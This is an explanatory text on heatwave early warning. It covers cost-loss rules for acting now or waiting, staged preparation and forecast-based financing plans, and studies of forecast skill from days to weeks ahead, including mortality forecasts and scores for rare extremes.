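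More notice would not solve every problem. In interviews about the summer of 2019 for *Heatwaves, hospitals and health system resilience in England*, staff said they lacked the time and capacity to respond to heat, and no clinician could recall receiving an alert. Alerts mostly went out by email, which junior doctors seldom read.

### Act now or wait

Suppose a care company can act now or wait until the last day, when it will know for certain whether heat is coming. Acting now costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100. Acting on the last day also costs 10 but leaves a loss of 40, because there is no longer time to finish all the work.

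If the company had to decide now or never, the basic cost-loss rule would apply, and it should act when the probability of heat is above 10/100, or 10%. The option to wait raises this threshold. Waiting costs nothing if no heat comes and 50 if it does, made up of 10 for the late action and 40 for the remaining loss. If the probability of heat is p, waiting costs 50p on average and acting now costs 10, so acting now is cheaper only when p is above 20%. At 15%, for example, acting now costs 10 and waiting costs 7.5 on average.

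In general, if C is the cost of acting and R is the loss that late action cannot prevent, the company should act now when

p > C / (C + R)

If late action works as well as early action, R is zero and the threshold is 100%, so the company should always wait. If late action prevents less loss than it costs, which in this example happens when R is above 90, the company would not act late, and the threshold returns to C/L, or 10%.

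R depends mainly on how long a measure takes. Suppose a heatwave lasts five days and causes 20 units of harm a day, and the company starts work the day before it begins. The measure costs 10 however late it starts.

| Time the measure needs | Hot days missed | R | Act early if probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0 | 0 | 100% (always wait) |
| 2 days | 1 | 20 | 33% |
| 3 days | 2 | 40 | 20% |
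| 4 days | 3 | 60 | 14% |
| 5 days | 4 | 80 | 11% |
| 6 days or more | 5 | 100 | 10% |

A heat plan should therefore have several probability thresholds, low ones for slow measures and high ones for quick measures. A single threshold would trigger quick measures such as messages too early or slow ones such as household lists too late.

### When the next forecast is uncertain too

The example overstates the value of waiting, because real forecasts are uncertain even on the last day. Suppose today's probability is 16%, and tomorrow it has a one-in-five chance of rising to 60% and otherwise falls to 5%. If it rises, the company acts late, at a cost of 10 plus an average remaining loss of 24 (60% of 40), for a total of 34. If it falls, the company does nothing and loses 5 on average. Waiting therefore costs 0.2 × 34 + 0.8 × 5 = 10.8 on average, slightly more than acting now, even though 16% is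 below the 20% threshold.

Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, work this out for an organiser who may have to cancel a Saturday event. Cancelling on Thursday costs C₂, cancelling on Friday costs more, C₁, and bad weather at the event costs L. The organiser should cancel on Thursday if

C₂ < p′C₁ + (1 − p′)p̂L

Here p′ is the chance, seen from Thursday, that Friday's forecast will be bad enough to make the organiser cancel, and p̂ is the chance of bad weather if Friday's forecast is not that bad. If Friday's forecast is perfect, p̂ is zero and p′ equals Thursday's probability of bad weather, so the rule simplifies to C₂/C₁. If acting early costs 10 and acting late costs 50, this is again 20%.

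To use the rule, a planner needs to know how much forecasts tend to change. Jewson and colleagues show that if forecasts are well calibrated, the variance of the change between two forecasts equals the earlier forecast's error variance minus the later one's. For example, if the typical error is 2.0 °C today and 1.2 °C on the last day, the forecast will typically move by 1.6 °C in between, since 2.0² − 1.2² = 1.6². If the errors follow a normal distribution, the care company's threshold is between 14% and 15%, compared with 10% for a planner who learns nothing by waiting and 20% for one who learns everything.

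*Decide now or wait for the next forecast?* (Messori, Jewson and Scher, 2022) tests a method for choosing whether to act now or wait. On artificial forecasts, the method always did at least as well as simpler strategies. On real temperature forecasts it did better overall, but for some costs the best of the simpler strategies beat it. Messori, Jewson and Scher suggest that weather services should consider publishing information on how their forecasts change. A planner could calculate this from an archive of past forecasts, but few councils have anyone to do it.

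Hurricane planners have worked on the same problem for longer. Regnier and Harr (2006), in *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall*, object that the usual cost-loss calculation ignores the value of waiting for a better forecast. In their model, instead of deciding once, the planner chooses whether to protect or wait at each forecast update, taking into account that later forecasts will be better. MacKenzie and Regnier (2015), in *A Hurricane Decision Simulator for the U.S. Marine Corps Reserve Forces*, draw on this model for a tool to train reservists in New Orleans. They show that waiting is tempting because, two days before a hurricane, the average error in its forecast wind speed is almost 14 knots, more than the gap between a weak category 2 storm and a category 3.

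The case for waiting to act is stronger for heatwaves than for hurricanes because a heatwave lasts for days. A cooling centre that opens on the second day still protects people for the rest of the heatwave. A hurricane does most of its damage in a few hours, and an evacuation that is half finished when it arrives may be worse than no evacuation.

Planners can also shorten the time they need. Kim and Bickel show that investing in faster evacuation lets a coastal town wait longer and decide with better information. For heat, the equivalent investments are a register of isolated residents, supplier contracts and volunteers trained before the summer. These reduce R, which raises the probability at which early action is worthwhile. Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen reached a similar result in an economic model, which the American Economic Association summarises in *Flexible decision-making and short-term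 forecasts* (2021). They found that when planners can adjust cheaply, accurate short-range forecasts are worth much more to them than long-range ones.

### Cheap steps first

Most planners can do some of the work now and leave the rest until the last day. Suppose the care company can spend 1 now on preparation, such as updating lists and putting staff on standby, and that this makes late action fully effective. If heat comes, it pays another 10 on the last day. This staged plan costs 1 + 10p on average, compared with 10 for acting now and 50p for waiting unprepared. It is the cheapest of the three for any probability of heat between 2.5% and 90%. The range is this wide because preparation costs little and reduces R from 40 to zero, and because the last forecast is certain. Weaker preparation would narrow the range.

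Under the Dhaka plan, volunteers begin training and collecting household data when either of two global forecast models, the European Centre's or the American GFS, shows at least 38 °C and a heat index of at least 38 on two consecutive days. This is expected to happen five to seven days ahead. Cash, water and rehydration salts are distributed two to three days ahead, at the same temperature threshold, but only if Bangladesh's own weather service agrees with one of the global models.

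Preparation can be expensive. About half of the Dhaka plan's budget of 499,930 Swiss francs goes on readiness and stock, which the Red Crescent pays for whether or not a heatwave comes. Most of the other half is cash for households, which cannot be recovered once it is handed out.

### When to stop

Staged plans need a rule for what to do if the forecast weakens. In Dhaka, a committee checks the forecast four, three and two days before the expected heat and cancels the action if the forecast no longer meets the second trigger. Once the Red Crescent has started handing out cash, it continues even if the forecast weakens.

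Under the Kyrgyz plan, the Red Crescent stops work if the chance of a heatwave is below 75% three days ahead. Forecasters send updates twice a day, and work resumes if a later forecast confirms the heat. IFRC puts the cost of stopping at about 23,600 francs, mostly for mobilising staff and volunteers. It describes this as 6.5% of the total budget, though it is nearer 5% of the published total of 499,151 francs.

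The decision to stop should depend on the remaining cost, not on money already spent, so a planner who was right to start at a given probability should usually continue at a slightly lower one. By this reasoning, a threshold of 75% looks very high. Under the wait-or-act rule, it is right only if a pause adds a loss of about a third of the remaining cost. With three days left and parcels to deliver to 2,500 households, the added loss could easily be larger.

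The simple rule ignores any limit on how often a plan can be activated. The Kyrgyz plan originally allowed one activation in five years, which IFRC has since raised to two. A false alarm therefore uses up money that the society might need for a worse heatwave later. This is a reason for caution, because it makes acting cost more than the price of the parcels.

### Releasing money on a forecast

In forecast-based financing, a funder agrees beforehand to release a fixed sum for fixed actions when a forecast reaches a set probability at a set lead time. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues proposed it because, by an estimate they cite, about 88% of aid money arrives after a disaster. In 2011, during months of urgent warnings of famine in Somalia, donors had provided only 47% of what the United Nations' appeal asked for. Within two months of the declaration of famine, they had given more than the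 original request.

In their method, planners list possible actions and cross out those they cannot finish within the lead time. For each remaining action, they use past forecasts to count how often acting at a given forecast probability would have been worthwhile and how often it would have been in vain, then choose a probability high enough to justify the cost. They then write down who must act, so that no official has to take personal responsibility for a decision that may prove unnecessary.

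According to Pereira Marghidan and colleagues, Red Cross and Red Crescent societies have written such plans for heat in Dhaka, Hanoi, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Greece. The activation of these plans is discussed with the case reports. In Pakistan, the Start Network, a group of aid agencies, releases money automatically when the heat index is forecast to exceed a threshold for several days in a row. Before the season starts, the network sets out the activities and their costs for mild, moderate and severe heat.

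Funds released automatically do not always arrive quickly. In Kyrgyzstan in 2025, the Red Crescent requested the money on 15 July and received it on 23 July, three days after the heat was forecast to start. The parcels arrived on time only because the society had supplier contracts and could cover the first costs itself. An organisation without either would have needed at least a week more lead time.

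### Choosing the trigger, action and lead time together

A plan's temperature threshold, probability threshold and lead time affect one another. Higher temperatures are rarer and forecasts weaken with longer lead times, and both change how often the event happens when it is forecast at a given probability. In *Bridging forecast verification and humanitarian decisions*, Lopez, Coughlan de Perez and colleagues (2018) therefore choose all three together for a particular action, by estimating what each combination would have saved. Their worked example uses rainfall forecasts and floods, while their earlier version (2015) used temperature forecasts and heatwaves.

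The test for each combination compares the expense with and without the forecast. MacLeod, Kniveton and Todd (2021), in *Playing the long game*, write it as

L(a + c) > C(a + b) + ΔC × b + Lc

where a is the number of hits, b the number of false alarms, c the number of misses, and ΔC the extra cost of acting in vain, beyond the cost of the action itself. Lopez and colleagues also include the losses that occur despite the action.

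They set three conditions for using the method in humanitarian work, the first being that planners count the harm done by acting on false alarms. If acting costs 10 units (C) and prevents a loss of 100 (L), acting on warnings is worthwhile as long as the false-alarm ratio is below 90%. If each false alarm also does 20 units of harm, for example by reducing trust or a later budget, the limit falls to 75%.

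Planners must also state what they want from the trigger, because the cheapest choice may not protect the most people. Suppose that over 1,000 days, 50 of them hot, a probability threshold of 50% gives 25 hits and 8 false alarms, and a threshold of 10% gives 45 hits and 155 false alarms. The higher threshold prevents 7.6 units of loss for each unit spent, and the lower one 2.3. A funder that wants the most protection for its money would choose 50%, but one that has promised to prevent at least 80% of the loss has to choose 10%. Lopez and colleagues call the first criterion maximising and the second satisficing, which means accepting any option that is good enough.

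The last condition is that planners can check whether their threshold saves money across all plausible costs and losses. In the example, the 50% threshold saves money as long as an unprotected hot day costs more than about 13, and the 10% threshold only if it costs more than about 44. This check matters for heat because estimates of how many deaths a measure prevents are so uncertain. If the loss is uncertain by a factor of three, the 50% threshold is much safer financially, though it misses half the hot days.

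MacLeod and colleagues report that humanitarian organisations have rarely applied the full method. They often lack records of forecast skill or good estimates of loss, and cannot easily put a price on suffering. Bangladesh's national heat plan, in development since 2025, uses a simpler method. Its planners tested forecast skill, but ranked actions by their expected effect, whether staff could finish them within the lead time, and whether institutions had the capacity.

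Even a well-chosen trigger can look like a failure for years. MacLeod and colleagues simulated one decision a year, based on a seasonal forecast, and found that more than a decade could pass before planners could be reasonably sure of having gained. With short-range forecasts, planners can normally tell sooner because each summer brings many of them, but not if the trigger is very rare. The Dhaka plan runs for five years and is designed for a temperature that the city reaches about once in seven years. If the years are independent, there is a 46% chance that the city will not reach that temperature during the plan.

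## Forecast archives: how well heatwaves are predicted one day to one month ahead

To choose a trigger and a lead time, a planner has to know how often forecasts have been right at each lead time. Researchers usually find out by running a current weather model on past dates, producing what forecasters call hindcasts or reforecasts. They start the model from the state of the atmosphere on, say, 1 July 2005, let it run for several weeks and compare each simulated day with what happened. They repeat this for hundreds of other starting dates. Scoring all the tenth days together, for example, shows how accurate the model is ten days ahead.

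Researchers can also score the forecasts that users received at the time, but weather services keep upgrading their models, so a ten-year archive mixes several versions, most of them worse than the current one. Hindcasts use one version throughout, but each has few runs because they take a lot of computing. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes 11 runs for each hindcast and 101 for each live forecast, so its hindcasts probably understate the skill of its live ensemble a little.

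Most studies check forecasts against a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a model. A reanalysis covers places without weather stations, but it can share errors with the forecast model, which makes the forecasts look more accurate than they would if checked against thermometer readings.

### Three and ten days ahead, worldwide

In *Global predictability of temperature extremes* (2018), Coughlan de Perez, van Aalst and colleagues used hindcasts to map where heatwave warnings could work. They divided the world into one-degree squares, about 110 km across at the equator, and defined a heatwave as two consecutive days on which both the daily maximum and minimum temperatures were above their 95th percentiles for that square, calculated from all days of the year. They tested ECMWF's model on 20 years of hindcasts and the US weather agency NOAA's model on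 31 years, at lead times of 3 and 10 days.

Both sets of hindcasts had 11 runs. If all 11 show a heatwave, simple counting gives a probability of 100%, far more certainty than 11 runs can justify. The team therefore added an imaginary twelfth run that always counts as half a heatwave. Eleven out of 11 then becomes 11.5 out of 12, or 96%, and none out of 11 becomes 0.5 out of 12, or 4%.

Coughlan de Perez and colleagues scored the forecasts by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which combines the hit rates and false-alarm rates at every probability threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen heatwave day had a higher forecast probability than a randomly chosen ordinary day. A forecast with no skill scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. They counted anything above 0.8 as good skill. Ten days ahead, ECMWF's model reached that level in 44% of populated areas and NOAA's in 34%.

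An AUC of 0.8 is a low standard for a public warning. As a rough guide, suppose that forecast probabilities, suitably rescaled, follow two bell curves of equal width, one for heatwave days and one for other days. At an AUC of 0.8, a warning threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate then catches only about 32% of heatwaves. If heatwaves occur on 2% of days, about 88% of the warnings are false. Achieving an 80% hit rate with the same false-alarm rate would require an AUC of about 0.96. Some of the areas that passed may score that high, since the category has no upper limit. The maps show where a ten-day warning is worth investigating, but a planner would still need local hit rates.

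The AUC also does not measure reliability. Halving every forecast probability leaves the AUC unchanged, but anyone who acts only when the probability reaches a fixed threshold would then act too rarely.

Forecasts made ten days ahead were most skilful in Eastern Europe, the Middle East, eastern India, most of Russia and the middle of North America. Outside the tropics, heat often comes with large, slow-moving high-pressure systems called blocks, which persist for days. Dry soil adds to the heat because more of the sun's energy warms the air instead of evaporating water. In India, heatwaves mostly occur before the monsoon, with a characteristic wind pattern and unusually dry ground.

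In the tropics, forecasts had good skill even ten days ahead in much of Brazil and parts of East Africa, but neither model could predict heatwaves in the Caribbean, much of Central Africa, or much of Indonesia and the surrounding islands. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues give several likely reasons. Many islands are too small for the models' grids, and heat there can be very local. Temperatures near tropical seas also vary little, so a shift in the large-scale winds does not bring much hotter air. The hottest 5% of days may then be barely hotter than the rest, which makes them hard to distinguish and possibly less dangerous. The team calls for research on whether these days harm health.

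Some of the low skill may be fixable. Forecasters need observations to start a model and to check it, and much of Africa has few. The two models also disagreed about how often extreme heat occurs there. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues expect better soil-moisture data, finer grids and local correction to raise skill in many regions, so a blank area on their map does not prove that heat is unpredictable there.

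They also checked the forecasts against 57 weather stations, many of them in large cities. Cities where forecasts scored well against the models' own reconstructions generally also had good scores against the stations, but the station scores were lower. The ranking of places is therefore more trustworthy than the scores. The maps looked very similar when they defined heatwaves with other percentiles and durations or used other scores.

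### Two to four weeks ahead in Europe

Korhonen, Hyvärinen and colleagues (2025), in *The probabilistic skill of extended-range heat wave forecasts over Europe*, extended the test to a month. They took 240 ECMWF hindcasts, started on the same 12 dates, a week apart, in every summer from 2000 to 2019, and measured how well they predicted heatwave days. A day counted as a heatwave day if the mean temperature over that day and the next four was in the top 10% for the summer. A five-day mean suits forecasts made weeks ahead, which cannot predict which particular day will be hot. It is also close to the five or six days that Finnish flats took to overheat in one study they cite. The definition covers nearly every hot spell of three days or more but only 26% of single hot days.

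The forecasts were scored with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a heatwave day and 0 for any other day. Heatwave days make up 10% of all days, so forecasting 10% every day would score 0.09. The Brier skill score is the proportion by which a forecast's Brier score is lower than 0.09.

In the first week the skill score was between 0.5 and 0.8 across Europe. In the second it was between 0.1 and 0.4, still better than forecasting the base rate in most places. In the third and fourth weeks it was between −0.1 and 0.2, and only some areas of eastern and southeastern Europe had skill distinguishable from chance. Most of the skill is therefore lost between the first week and the second.

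The team also calculated the share of days that turned out to be heatwave days at each forecast probability, as the table shows.

| Forecast probability | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 1% | 4% | 6% | 8% |
| Below 33% | 2% | 7% | 10% | 11% |
| 33% to 66% | 45% | 39% | 30% | 28% |
| Above 66% | 86% | 68% | 67% | 38% |

In weeks 3 and 4, forecasts that give heat a probability below 33% are almost uninformative, because heat follows them about as often as it occurs anyway. Forecasts above 66% look surprisingly good in week 3, when heat followed two-thirds of them, but they were too rare to raise the overall score much. By week 4, heat followed fewer than half of them.

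Many false alarms in the first week were near misses. When forecast probabilities were above 66%, 14% of days fell short of the 90th percentile, but nearly two-thirds of those were still above the 85th. A carer's extra visits on those days would still have been largely worthwhile. In week 4, most false alarms came on days well below the 90th percentile.

### Why a heatwave is easier to continue than to start

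Forecasts three weeks ahead were noticeably better at predicting the persistence of long heatwaves. If a heatwave was under way or about to start when the run began, the model gave higher probabilities to the heatwave's third, fourth and fifth weeks than to days outside it. Four weeks ahead, this difference was very small.

The likely reason is that the conditions sustaining the heat are already in the model's starting state. To predict that an existing heatwave will last, the model only has to maintain an atmospheric block and dry ground, both of which did persist in very long heatwaves. Predicting a new heatwave three weeks ahead is harder because the model must correctly simulate a chain of weather systems that do not yet exist.

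Very long heatwaves are rare, so a handful of summers could have produced the result. Korhonen and colleagues repeated the analysis without 2010, when Eastern Europe had an exceptionally long heatwave, and the pattern held for forecasts up to three weeks ahead. A separate test excluded each grid square's summer with the longest heatwave. Most skill scores changed by 0.05 or less, but in Eastern Europe they fell by as much as 0.1 in weeks 2 to 4, so some of the long-range skill there comes from single events.

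Three weeks ahead, forecasters can say little about whether a heatwave will begin, but once one has begun they can give a rough indication of whether it will last. Hospital managers can use that indication, because that is when they have to decide whether to cancel leave and hire relief staff. The forecasts were less accurate about exact dates. Even one and two weeks ahead, they tended to overestimate the probability of a heatwave on the day or two before it started and after it ended.

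More recent models have improved forecasts more in week 2 than in later weeks. In its evaluation of forecasts up to the 2023 upgrade, ECMWF reports a distinct improvement in temperature forecasts two weeks ahead and only marginal improvements for weeks 3 and 4.

### Turning long-range probabilities into alerts

At the European Geosciences Union's 2026 conference, Korhonen and Gregow (2026) presented rules for turning these forecasts into alerts, in *Development of Forecast and Alert Logic for Extended-Range Heatwave Early Warning*. The rules start from the probability of a heatwave, then take into account how much the runs disagree, whether a heatwave is already under way, and how warm the North Atlantic is compared with normal. They assign one of several alert levels, from no action to a risk of high-impact heat.

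The other three inputs could add information at long lead times, when forecast probabilities are not perfectly reliable and do not reflect everything known, so a 40% chance may mean something different if a heatwave is already under way. Heat followed fewer than a third of the middling forecasts in weeks 3 and 4, so a rule that separates the trustworthy ones from the rest could be useful. The results on persistence make an ongoing heatwave the best-supported input. The conference abstract gives no hit rates or false-alarm ratios for the alert levels, which a service would need before committing staff or money to an alert.

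Weather services have already run such forecasts routinely. *Operational setup and skill analysis of a sub-seasonal forecasting system* (Noti, Spirig and colleagues, 2022) describes a system set up by MeteoSwiss, the Swiss weather service, that corrects ECMWF's month-ahead forecasts for individual weather stations across Europe to identify risks of heat stress. Its intended users included workers and employers.

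### What the forecasts are worth

A care home cannot tell from a skill score whether to act on a forecast. Almeida and colleagues measured relative economic value, the share of a perfect forecast's saving that a user gets, at lead times of up to ten days. They tested their 49-run AI ensemble on 2018, a year they had kept out of its training. The events were temperatures in the top or bottom 10% at each weather station.

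The ensemble's peak value fell from between 0.68 and 0.71 one day ahead to between 0.26 and 0.27 ten days ahead. The peak value of a single forecast from the ensemble's underlying model fell from 0.47 to 0.05 or less, so by day 10 almost all the remaining value comes from having probabilities.

A peak value of 0.27 means that the hit rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by only 0.27. For example, the forecasts could catch 40% of the unusually warm days and warn on 13% of the others, and about three warnings in four would then be false. A user with a ratio of 0.1 would still be right to act on them.

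One day ahead, warnings of unusual warmth helped users with cost-loss ratios as high as 0.71, but from day 7 the gains shifted towards users with lower ratios. High probabilities are rare at long lead times, so a user who needs a 50% chance before acting hardly ever gets one. A user who would act at 5% can still use the forecast, because it shows on which days the chance is well below that. A ten-day forecast is therefore mainly useful for low-cost steps, such as updating lists of isolated residents, or when the potential losses are very large.

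Each simulated user acted when the forecast probability reached the user's own ratio, so these value curves, unlike many published ones, do not assume a threshold chosen with hindsight. But the test covers only one year and only temperatures at midnight Greenwich time, which is night in Europe and early evening in Chicago, so it is weak evidence about the hottest hour of the day. Averaged over six weather variables, the AI ensemble's errors were also 71% larger than those of ECMWF's ensemble one day ahead and 9–17% larger by day 10, so the best current forecasts are probably worth more than these curves show. As Almeida and colleagues note, GenCast had already shown that an AI ensemble could have more economic value than the leading conventional one.

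Value also varied by region. At about 60 stations in West Africa, the ensemble's peak value for unusual warmth was only 0.37 one day ahead, but it was still 0.29 five days ahead. If forecasts elsewhere in the tropics also start out weaker and lose little value by day five, a planner there would give up little by using the five-day forecast instead of the one-day forecast, though neither would be very good.

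The table of outcomes from Korhonen and colleagues gives a rough idea of who could gain from forecasts at longer lead times. By the cost-loss rule, a forecast can help only users whose cost-loss ratio lies between the chance of heat after its lowest probabilities and the chance after its highest. For forecasts in the first week, that range is 1–86%. It narrows to 4–68% in the second week, 6–67% in the third and 8–38% in the fourth.

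Users near the ends of these ranges gain very little, and so do most users in weeks 3 and 4, because the forecast is seldom confident. The Brier skill score, which is also the average value over all ratios, was close to zero in most of Europe in week 3. A care home with a ratio of 5% is better off keeping its cheap precautions running at that lead time, whatever the forecast shows.

### From temperature to deaths

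Some services, such as Italy's, also forecast deaths, using the forecast temperature and the past relationship between temperature and deaths in the region. This should make warnings more relevant, since 30 °C is far more dangerous in Stockholm than in Seville. It can also make them less accurate, because deaths rise steeply with temperature in hot weather, so a small error in the forecast temperature can cause a large error in the predicted deaths.

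Åström, Ebi and colleagues (2014), in *Developing a Heatwave Early Warning System for Sweden*, tested this for Stockholm with ECMWF forecasts issued between 1998 and 2007. In their simplest sloping model, deaths rose by 1.4% for each degree that the three-day average maximum temperature rose above 21.7 °C. They defined a "risk day" as one with at least 6% more deaths than normal, which in this model corresponds to a three-day average of 26 °C.

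The forecasts were too cool on hot days, and increasingly so with lead time. The team therefore also tried a simple linear correction.

| | 1 day ahead | 2 days ahead | 3 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, original forecasts | 79% | 56% | 19% |
| Hit rate, corrected forecasts | 88% | 72% | 47% |
| False-alarm ratio, original forecasts | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| False-alarm ratio, corrected forecasts | 2% | 3% | 7% |

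Three days ahead, the original forecasts missed four-fifths of the risk days and raised no false alarms. For a hazard with a low cost-loss ratio, this suggests the threshold is much too high. For every 100 risk days, the correction added 28 hits and about four false alarms. Almost any health service would accept that trade-off, and most should lower the threshold further.

The most complex of the four models, which lets the effect of heat build up over several days, explained past deaths slightly better than the others. With uncorrected forecasts it did much worse, with a hit rate of 62% one day ahead and 5% two days ahead. Åström and colleagues conclude that the most accurate description of heat and mortality may not be the most suitable for a warning system.

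The hit rates are out of date because they come from single forecast runs, on a grid of about 50 km until 2005, and later models are much better. The corrected figures also make the forecasts look too good, because the team fitted and tested the correction on the same ten summers. The cool bias is still worth checking for in any system that warns at a fixed temperature.

### August 2003

Lowe, García-Díez and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of an Early-Warning System for Heat Wave-Related Mortality in Europe*, tested whether a mortality forecast could have anticipated the August 2003 heatwave, Europe's worst of that period. They divided 16 countries into 54 areas and tried to predict which areas would have average mortality over 1–15 August above an emergency threshold, set at the level exceeded on a quarter of that area's warm-weather days. They ran the mortality model first with observed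 temperatures, then with hindcasts started between one day and three months earlier.

| Temperatures used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Observed | 0.97 |
| Forecast 1 day ahead | 0.81 |
| Forecast 4 days ahead | 0.76 |
| Forecast 8 days ahead | 0.43 |
| Forecast 11 days ahead | 0.21 |
| Forecast 1 month ahead | 0.22 |
| Forecast 3 months ahead | 0.36 |

Given the right temperatures, the model identified nearly all the areas in danger, so Lowe and colleagues attribute the failure at longer lead times to the weather forecasts. At lead times of eight days or more, the scores are below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. The forecasts missed the record heat in the west and instead showed a warm spell in southern Italy, where deaths did not reach the emergency level.

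The AUC here compares areas within a single event, so it measures whether the forecast pointed to the right parts of Europe, not how often it would raise a false alarm in a normal summer. Each forecast also covered 15 days. The "one day ahead" forecast started on 30 July but had to predict the average up to 15 August, much of it more than a week away, so its skill is better than the label suggests.

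Even three months ahead, the model gave some warning of excess deaths in parts of Spain and southwestern England. Lowe and colleagues note that seasonal forecasts are known to have some skill in those parts of Spain, but accept that the match may be a coincidence. The test covered only one heatwave and 54 areas, and a few areas will match any forecast by chance.

### The continental system

ISGlobal, a research institute in Barcelona, has since published death forecasts for much of Europe on a public website, Forecaster.health. Quijal-Zamorano, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Forecast skill assessment of an operational continental heat-cold-health forecasting system*, tested the method on 147 regions in 16 countries. They fitted a curve to each region's daily deaths from 1998 to 2012. They then corrected each of ECMWF's 50-run forecasts from 2009 to 2020 for its average error over the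 previous 30 days and applied the curves to the corrected forecasts.

The reference forecast was what had happened on the same calendar date in other years. The team defined the skill horizon as the lead time at which the forecast's errors were only 20% smaller than the reference's.

| | Temperature | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | 9.5 days | 8.3 days |
| Winter | 10.7 days | 10.5 days |

Converting a temperature forecast into a forecast of deaths loses almost no lead time in winter but more than a day in summer. Temperature forecasts made five days ahead explained 94% of the daily variation in summer temperature across the study area, and death forecasts explained 90% of the variation in deaths. Nine days ahead, the figures were 62% and 48%.

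Much of the summer loss comes from the shape of the curves. Each region has a temperature at which the fewest people die, and deaths rise on either side of it, much more steeply on the hot side. Winter days are all on the cold side, but summer days fall on both, so the same forecast error can raise or lower the estimate of deaths. The regions with the most summer days below that temperature lost the most skill, up to two days in parts of western and central Europe. Regions around the Mediterranean, where heat is deadliest, lost less.

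The "observed" deaths in this test are estimates. Death certificates seldom record heat as a cause, so Quijal-Zamorano and colleagues calculated the deaths by putting observed temperatures through the same curves as the forecast temperatures. Any error in a curve cancels out in the comparison. The horizon of 8.3 days therefore measures how far ahead the system can predict its own estimate of heat deaths, and the match with actual deaths must be somewhat worse. The curves are also fixed at 1998–2012, before many countries had much experience with heat plans.

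The result is consistent with the one for 2003. The continental figure averages 12 summers of mostly ordinary days, and an ordinary warm week is much easier to predict than record heat. The weather models had also improved.

Janoš, Quijal-Zamorano and colleagues (2025) found in *Heat-related mortality in Europe during 2024 and health emergency forecasting* that heat-health emergencies can be forecast reliably at least a week ahead, according to the journal's briefing, *Reliable forecasts of heat-health emergencies at least one week in advance*. The team had switched from weekly to daily death records because the weekly ones had led it to underestimate heat deaths by 5–20%, according to ISGlobal's *Over 62,700 Deaths Associated with Record-breaking Heat During the Summer of 2024* (2025). A separate Uppsala University model, tested on the summers of 2022 and 2023, also gave about a week's notice,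 its lead author Emma Holmberg told Karmactive in *New System Predicts Heat-Related Deaths a Week Before Heatwaves Strike Europe*.

The website issues separate warnings by sex and age group, each from its own curve, up to 15 days ahead (Medical Xpress, 2024), but the tested summer death forecasts stopped being better than the calendar at 11.5 days. Quijal-Zamorano and colleagues scored deaths only for the population as a whole, so the skill for people over 85, who account for so many of the deaths, is unknown. Their horizon is unlikely to differ by many days, because it depends mostly on the temperature forecast, which is the same for everyone. But a steeper curve magnifies errors more, so the estimates for the very old could be the least certain in absolute terms.

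### Hot days, disasters and cities

Most of these scores come from days that are hot but not disastrous. The hottest 10% of summer days is about nine days a summer. Researchers choose such events because they need enough cases. The hottest 1% of days over 20 summers is only 18 days, many of them in the same few heatwaves. A model can therefore score well on ordinary hot spells and still fail on the kind of heat it has rarely or never simulated, as in the Pacific Northwest in 2021.

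Coughlan de Perez and colleagues and Korhonen and colleagues defined a hot forecast relative to each model's own climate, which removes a uniform error such as running 2 °C too cool. A service that warns at a fixed threshold, such as 30 °C, has to correct that error itself, or it will miss heatwaves that these studies counted as hits. ECMWF's hindcasts ran cooler than the reanalysis, and the difference grew with lead time.

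The size of the grid squares adds to the difference. The European month-ahead study used squares of about 360 by 220 km at the latitude of Prague, nearly the area of Austria, with one temperature for each. Inner cities, where many of the people at risk live, are hotter than the average of such a square, above all at night. Scores for grid squares also don't measure how well forecasts predict the heat inside a top-floor flat.

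A city can work around part of this by converting its warning threshold to the model's equivalent. If 30 °C is exceeded on 3% of summer days at the city's weather station, the warning service finds the temperature that the model's hindcasts exceed on 3% of summer days at the same lead time, and warns when the live forecast exceeds it. The service has to repeat the calculation for each lead time and after every model upgrade. For the most extreme thresholds, it will have only a few past days to use.

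## Forecast archives: heat that breaks records

A town may have no past cases of the heat its planners fear most, and even ten would be too few to measure a forecast's hit rate reliably. Suppose a service catches half of all record-hot days in the long run. Over ten such days, it could catch anywhere from two to eight by chance, so its measured hit rate could be as low as 20% or as high as 80%. If several of the ten days belong to one heatwave, they are nearly the same case, and the uncertainty is even wider.

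To get enough cases, researchers pool data from thousands of places. But most of the usual scores fall towards zero as the event becomes rarer, even if the model stays the same.

### Scores that shrink with rarity

Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, examined six years of rainfall forecasts for Eskdalemuir in Scotland. As they raised the amount of rain that counted as an event, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate both fell towards zero.

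They also describe how fast hits decline as events become rarer. If the forecaster first adjusts the forecasts to predict the event as often as it happens, the share of days that are hits is, for rare events, roughly proportional to the base rate raised to the power 2/(1 + l). Here l measures how well forecasts and observations match at the extremes. It is 1 if hits decline in proportion to the events, and 0 if they decline as fast as they would for random forecasts. For the Scottish rain, l was about two-thirds.

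The table applies this rule to 100,000 days, with l at two-thirds and the constant of proportionality at 1.

| | Event on 10% of days | Event on 1% of days | Event on 0.1% of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Hits | 6,310 | 398 | 25 |
| False alarms | 3,690 | 602 | 75 |
| Hits expected by chance | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Hit rate (H) | 63% | 40% | 25% |
| False-alarm rate (F) | 4.1% | 0.61% | 0.075% |
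| H − F | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Extremal dependence index | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The hit rate falls from 63% for the common event to 25% for the rarest, but the forecaster's skill relative to chance rises, from six times as many hits as chance would give to about 250 times as many.

The last row is Ferro and Stephenson's remedy:

EDI = (log F − log H) / (log F + log H)

The extremal dependence index (EDI) is 1 for a perfect forecast and about 0 for random forecasts. As the event becomes rarer, the index settles at l instead of falling to zero. A symmetric version, SEDI, adds terms in 1 − F and 1 − H so that the score stays the same if "event" and "no event" are swapped. Both replace an older index that ignored false alarms, so a forecaster could get a perfect score by forecasting the event every day.

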